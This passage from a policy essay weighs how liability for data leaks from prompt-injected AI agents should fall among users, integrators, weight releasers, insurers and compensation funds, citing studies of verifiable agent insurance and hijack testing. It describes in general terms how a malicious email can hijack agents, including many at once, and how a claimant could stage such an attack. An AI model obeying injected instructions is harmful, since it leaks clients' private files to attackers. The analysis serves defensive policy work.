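A bargain is harder to reach when the weights are a free download. If C has 1,000 customers, the training is worth €25,000 to C but costs A €200,000. At least eight companies of C's size would have to share the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay, since everyone gets the better weights anyway. C may also have nobody to negotiate with if A publishes the file under a standard licence and doesn't answer email. Making C liable would still get the gate installed, which provides most of the benefit in this example.

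The biggest weakness of this position is that a home-made agent has no integrator. If having to cover leaks raises the price of C's agent, some bookkeepers will download the parts and connect them without C. They would have no gate unless B switched one on by default, and their clients would have no company to sue. Making B liable would give those clients someone to sue in theory, but B may be a handful of volunteers.

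### The case for charging users

Only users know what they have connected to an agent, and they benefit from using it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes making users strictly liable in criminal law for risks that are common knowledge. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, would also keep the user primarily responsible, but their proposal concerns regulated businesses such as banks.

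The main difficulty, which Krook also identifies, is that users can't predict how an agent will behave, partly because outsiders can inject instructions. Security researchers know about prompt injection, but bookkeepers probably don't. People who underestimate a risk buy too little protection from it and don't look for safer products. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a widespread view that this has happened with software in general, because buyers can't judge its security and makers therefore feel little pressure to improve it.

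Shavell contrasts two products that help show what users should be responsible for. People who buy a microwave oven know little about radiation and can't do much to reduce it, so strict liability for the manufacturer makes sense. Businesses that buy commercial freezers know that freezers break down, and they decide how much food to put in them. If manufacturers had to pay for all the spoiled food, their customers would store too much.

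Like radiation, a model's weakness to prompt injection is invisible to the user, who can't fix it. But a bookkeeper who runs an agent decides how many tax files it can open, just as a restaurant decides how much meat to put in its freezer. It would be reasonable to hold the bookkeeper responsible for giving the agent 200 clients' files when it needed one, and the model's makers responsible for how easily a stranger's email can hijack it.

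A user who removes a safeguard on purpose has a weaker claim against the developer. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, a developer whose safety measures were robust and reasonable isn't liable when a user deliberately gets around them, unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. If B's gate constantly interrupts ordinary work, B should expect people to switch it off.

### Insurance and compensation funds

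Liability doesn't deter anyone if victims don't sue. Shavell gives an example in which an injurer could almost eliminate a loss of 100 by spending 1. The victim would have to spend 200 on a lawsuit to recover the 100, so the victim doesn't sue and the injurer doesn't take care. A client who could claim €100 for a leaked tax file faces the same problem. Insurance makes money available when a victim sues, but it doesn't solve this problem. A fund with a simple claims procedure could pay victims without a lawsuit.

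Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue for insurance. Insurers can charge less for safer agents and require tests before offering cover. They did this with electricity, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with its dangers. Trout and colleagues expect cover for AI agents with limits in the billions to be possible by 2030, if the industry cooperates. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, so some optimism is to be expected, but the report describes the obstacles frankly.

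Most insurance for agents today is "silent", meaning a general policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. The bookkeeper may therefore be covered without knowing it, or may find out only after a leak that the insurer disputes the cover. Insurers are also adding exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding some losses that could hit many customers at once, such as those from failures of upstream model providers. An insurer could try to apply such an exclusion to a hijack that succeeded because the model was weak, leaving the bookkeeper without cover for the loss.

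Insurers that exclude losses from hijacked agents have a legitimate worry. They can cover house fires because fires rarely hit all their customers on the same day. If 10,000 bookkeepers run the same weights and scaffold, one well-written email could hijack all of their agents.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to pay users without a lawsuit. An agent's provider puts down a deposit and makes a promise about the agent's behavior, for example that it will email only people on a list. Software records each action the agent takes. If a user reports a broken promise and an independent verifier confirms it from the record, the user receives a fixed payment from the deposit. A provider that can't produce a valid record within three days loses the claim.

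Hua and colleagues built a version that works with OpenClaw. In three benchmarks it detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents to record permissions and actions more clearly. About 7% of its findings on compliant behaviour were false alarms.

C could offer such a promise, but a home-made agent has no provider to put down the deposit. The system also assumes that nobody tampers with the recording software, which is hard to guarantee when it runs on the claimant's own computer. A dishonest bookkeeper could send the agent a malicious email and collect the payment. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because an agent should keep its promises whoever attacks it. In their example, the deposit covers ten payments, so an email that worked on hundreds of customers would leave most of them waiting for payment. The money also goes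 to the user, not to the client whose file leaked.

A public fund could pay the client directly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) credits Trout and Kierans and colleagues with arguments for liability rules, indemnities or public backstops for agents. It also cites analyses by Leung and colleagues and Afroze that cover mutual pools. But the backstops that Trout and colleagues discuss are for catastrophes, not for a bookkeeper's leak. A closer precedent is the guarantee fund that each EU country must have for victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers. The client is in much the same position if the attacker is anonymous and the bookkeeper is bankrupt.

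The hard part is deciding who pays into the fund. In the worked example, the fund would need about €25 per installation per year, plus administrative costs, even if every agent had a gate and a well-trained model. Drivers' insurance premiums can finance a road accident fund because cars have registrations, but nobody registers a downloaded agent. A charge on packaged agents would make C's customers pay for leaks from home-made agents, which are probably less secure. Compulsory insurance for people who handle others' financial records seems more practical. Germany already requires tax advisers to have liability insurance, and their insurers could ask about agents.

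### When one of the liable parties can't pay

The four positions can be combined. In *Information Security and Externalities*, the security expert Schneier argues that no single party should bear all the liability for a software attack. But if several parties share it, the law must specify what happens when one of them can't pay.

Suppose a fraudster uses a leaked file to take €5,000 from a client. A court finds the bookkeeper 60% at fault, C 30% and A 10%, and the bookkeeper is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, C pays €1,500 and A pays €500, so the client loses €3,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full €5,000 from either C or A, and whoever pays has to try to recover the others' shares from them. Some US states make a defendant liable for the full amount only if it bears more than half the fault. That rule wouldn't help the client here, because the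 only defendant above that threshold is the bankrupt bookkeeper.

Joint and several liability protects the client, the only person in the case who did nothing wrong. It also gives C a reason to care whether its customers are insured and use safe settings. But it is harsh on a wealthy party with a small share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a defendant 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss has to pay $99,000 because the other defendant has less money. The victim, also 1% at fault, bears the remaining $1,000. A well-known weight releaser could end up paying the shares of every bankrupt user of its model, which would revive the worry about open releases even under a negligence rule. The burden on C is easier to defend, since C can include it in the installer's price and choose its customers.

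Blame can also fall on the wrong person before the cost is divided. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned part of the fault to the AI system. When told that an AI can't be legally at fault, these participants moved some of that blame to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on the method of calculation. Telling participants about the legal consequences rarely changed their view of the facts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims lose less when blame shifts. The figures are only a rough guide because the participants didn't discuss the cases with each other, as a real jury would.

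A party that can't pay also has less reason to be careful, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the €200 in the worked example comes from a 1-in-600 chance of a €120,000 loss, and the bookkeeper owns only €10,000. The bookkeeper then expects to pay about €17 a year. If nobody else has taken precautions, the folder restriction would halve the risk and prevent €100 of expected loss, but it costs €10 and saves the bookkeeper only about €8. Raising the compensation wouldn't help, because the bookkeeper couldn't pay it. Compulsory insurance could help, and so could a rule that makes C ship the agent with narrow access by default.

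### Safe harbours for published hijack tests

A safe harbour would protect releasers from some claims if they tested their models for hijacking and published the results. The best argument for one is that the law can otherwise discourage testing. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing about any risk its own assessments uncovered. Shavell describes the same problem in product research, where starting an investigation can create evidence that a company should have done more. A releaser that never tests its model has no damaging results to disclose, and C and the bookkeeper then have to choose a model without knowing how easy it is to hijack.

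Protecting developers merely for publishing a score would produce more information but could weaken their incentive to train. A could skip the training, publish a very poor score, keep its protection and save the €2. In the worked example, the total cost would then be €55 instead of €32, unless enough integrators avoided the model to persuade A to train it.

Limiting protection to models that pass a test would restore that incentive, but its effect would depend on the test. A releaser could choose a fixed attack that its model handles perfectly. Huang (2024), in *Incentivizing Secure Software Development*, models a similar arrangement in which vendors escape liability if they pass an audit, and finds that a good audit is "highly accurate and less strict". This makes sense for hijacks, because an inaccurate test would protect careless releasers and fail careful ones, and a pass mark that no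 small model could reach would give the makers of small models no reason to try.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) suggest giving people's agents a right to access websites as long as they meet verifiable requirements. A safe harbour for those who release model weights could be conditional in the same way. An independent tester would use attacks that adapt to the model and publish how many attempts they took to succeed. The protection would expire after about a year unless the releaser retested the model against newer attacks. It should cover only claims that the releaser trained the model badly, not claims about false advertising or ordinary bugs in the published files.

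Testing the weights is also a poor guide to how the finished agent behaves, so A's score shouldn't protect C. To qualify for a safe harbour, C should have to test its own combination of model, scaffold and settings.

EU countries have limited room to try this. They can't make their rules more or less strict than the PLD except where it allows this, and it contains no safe harbour for tested models. A national parliament could protect A from negligence claims under its own law, but not from claims under the PLD.
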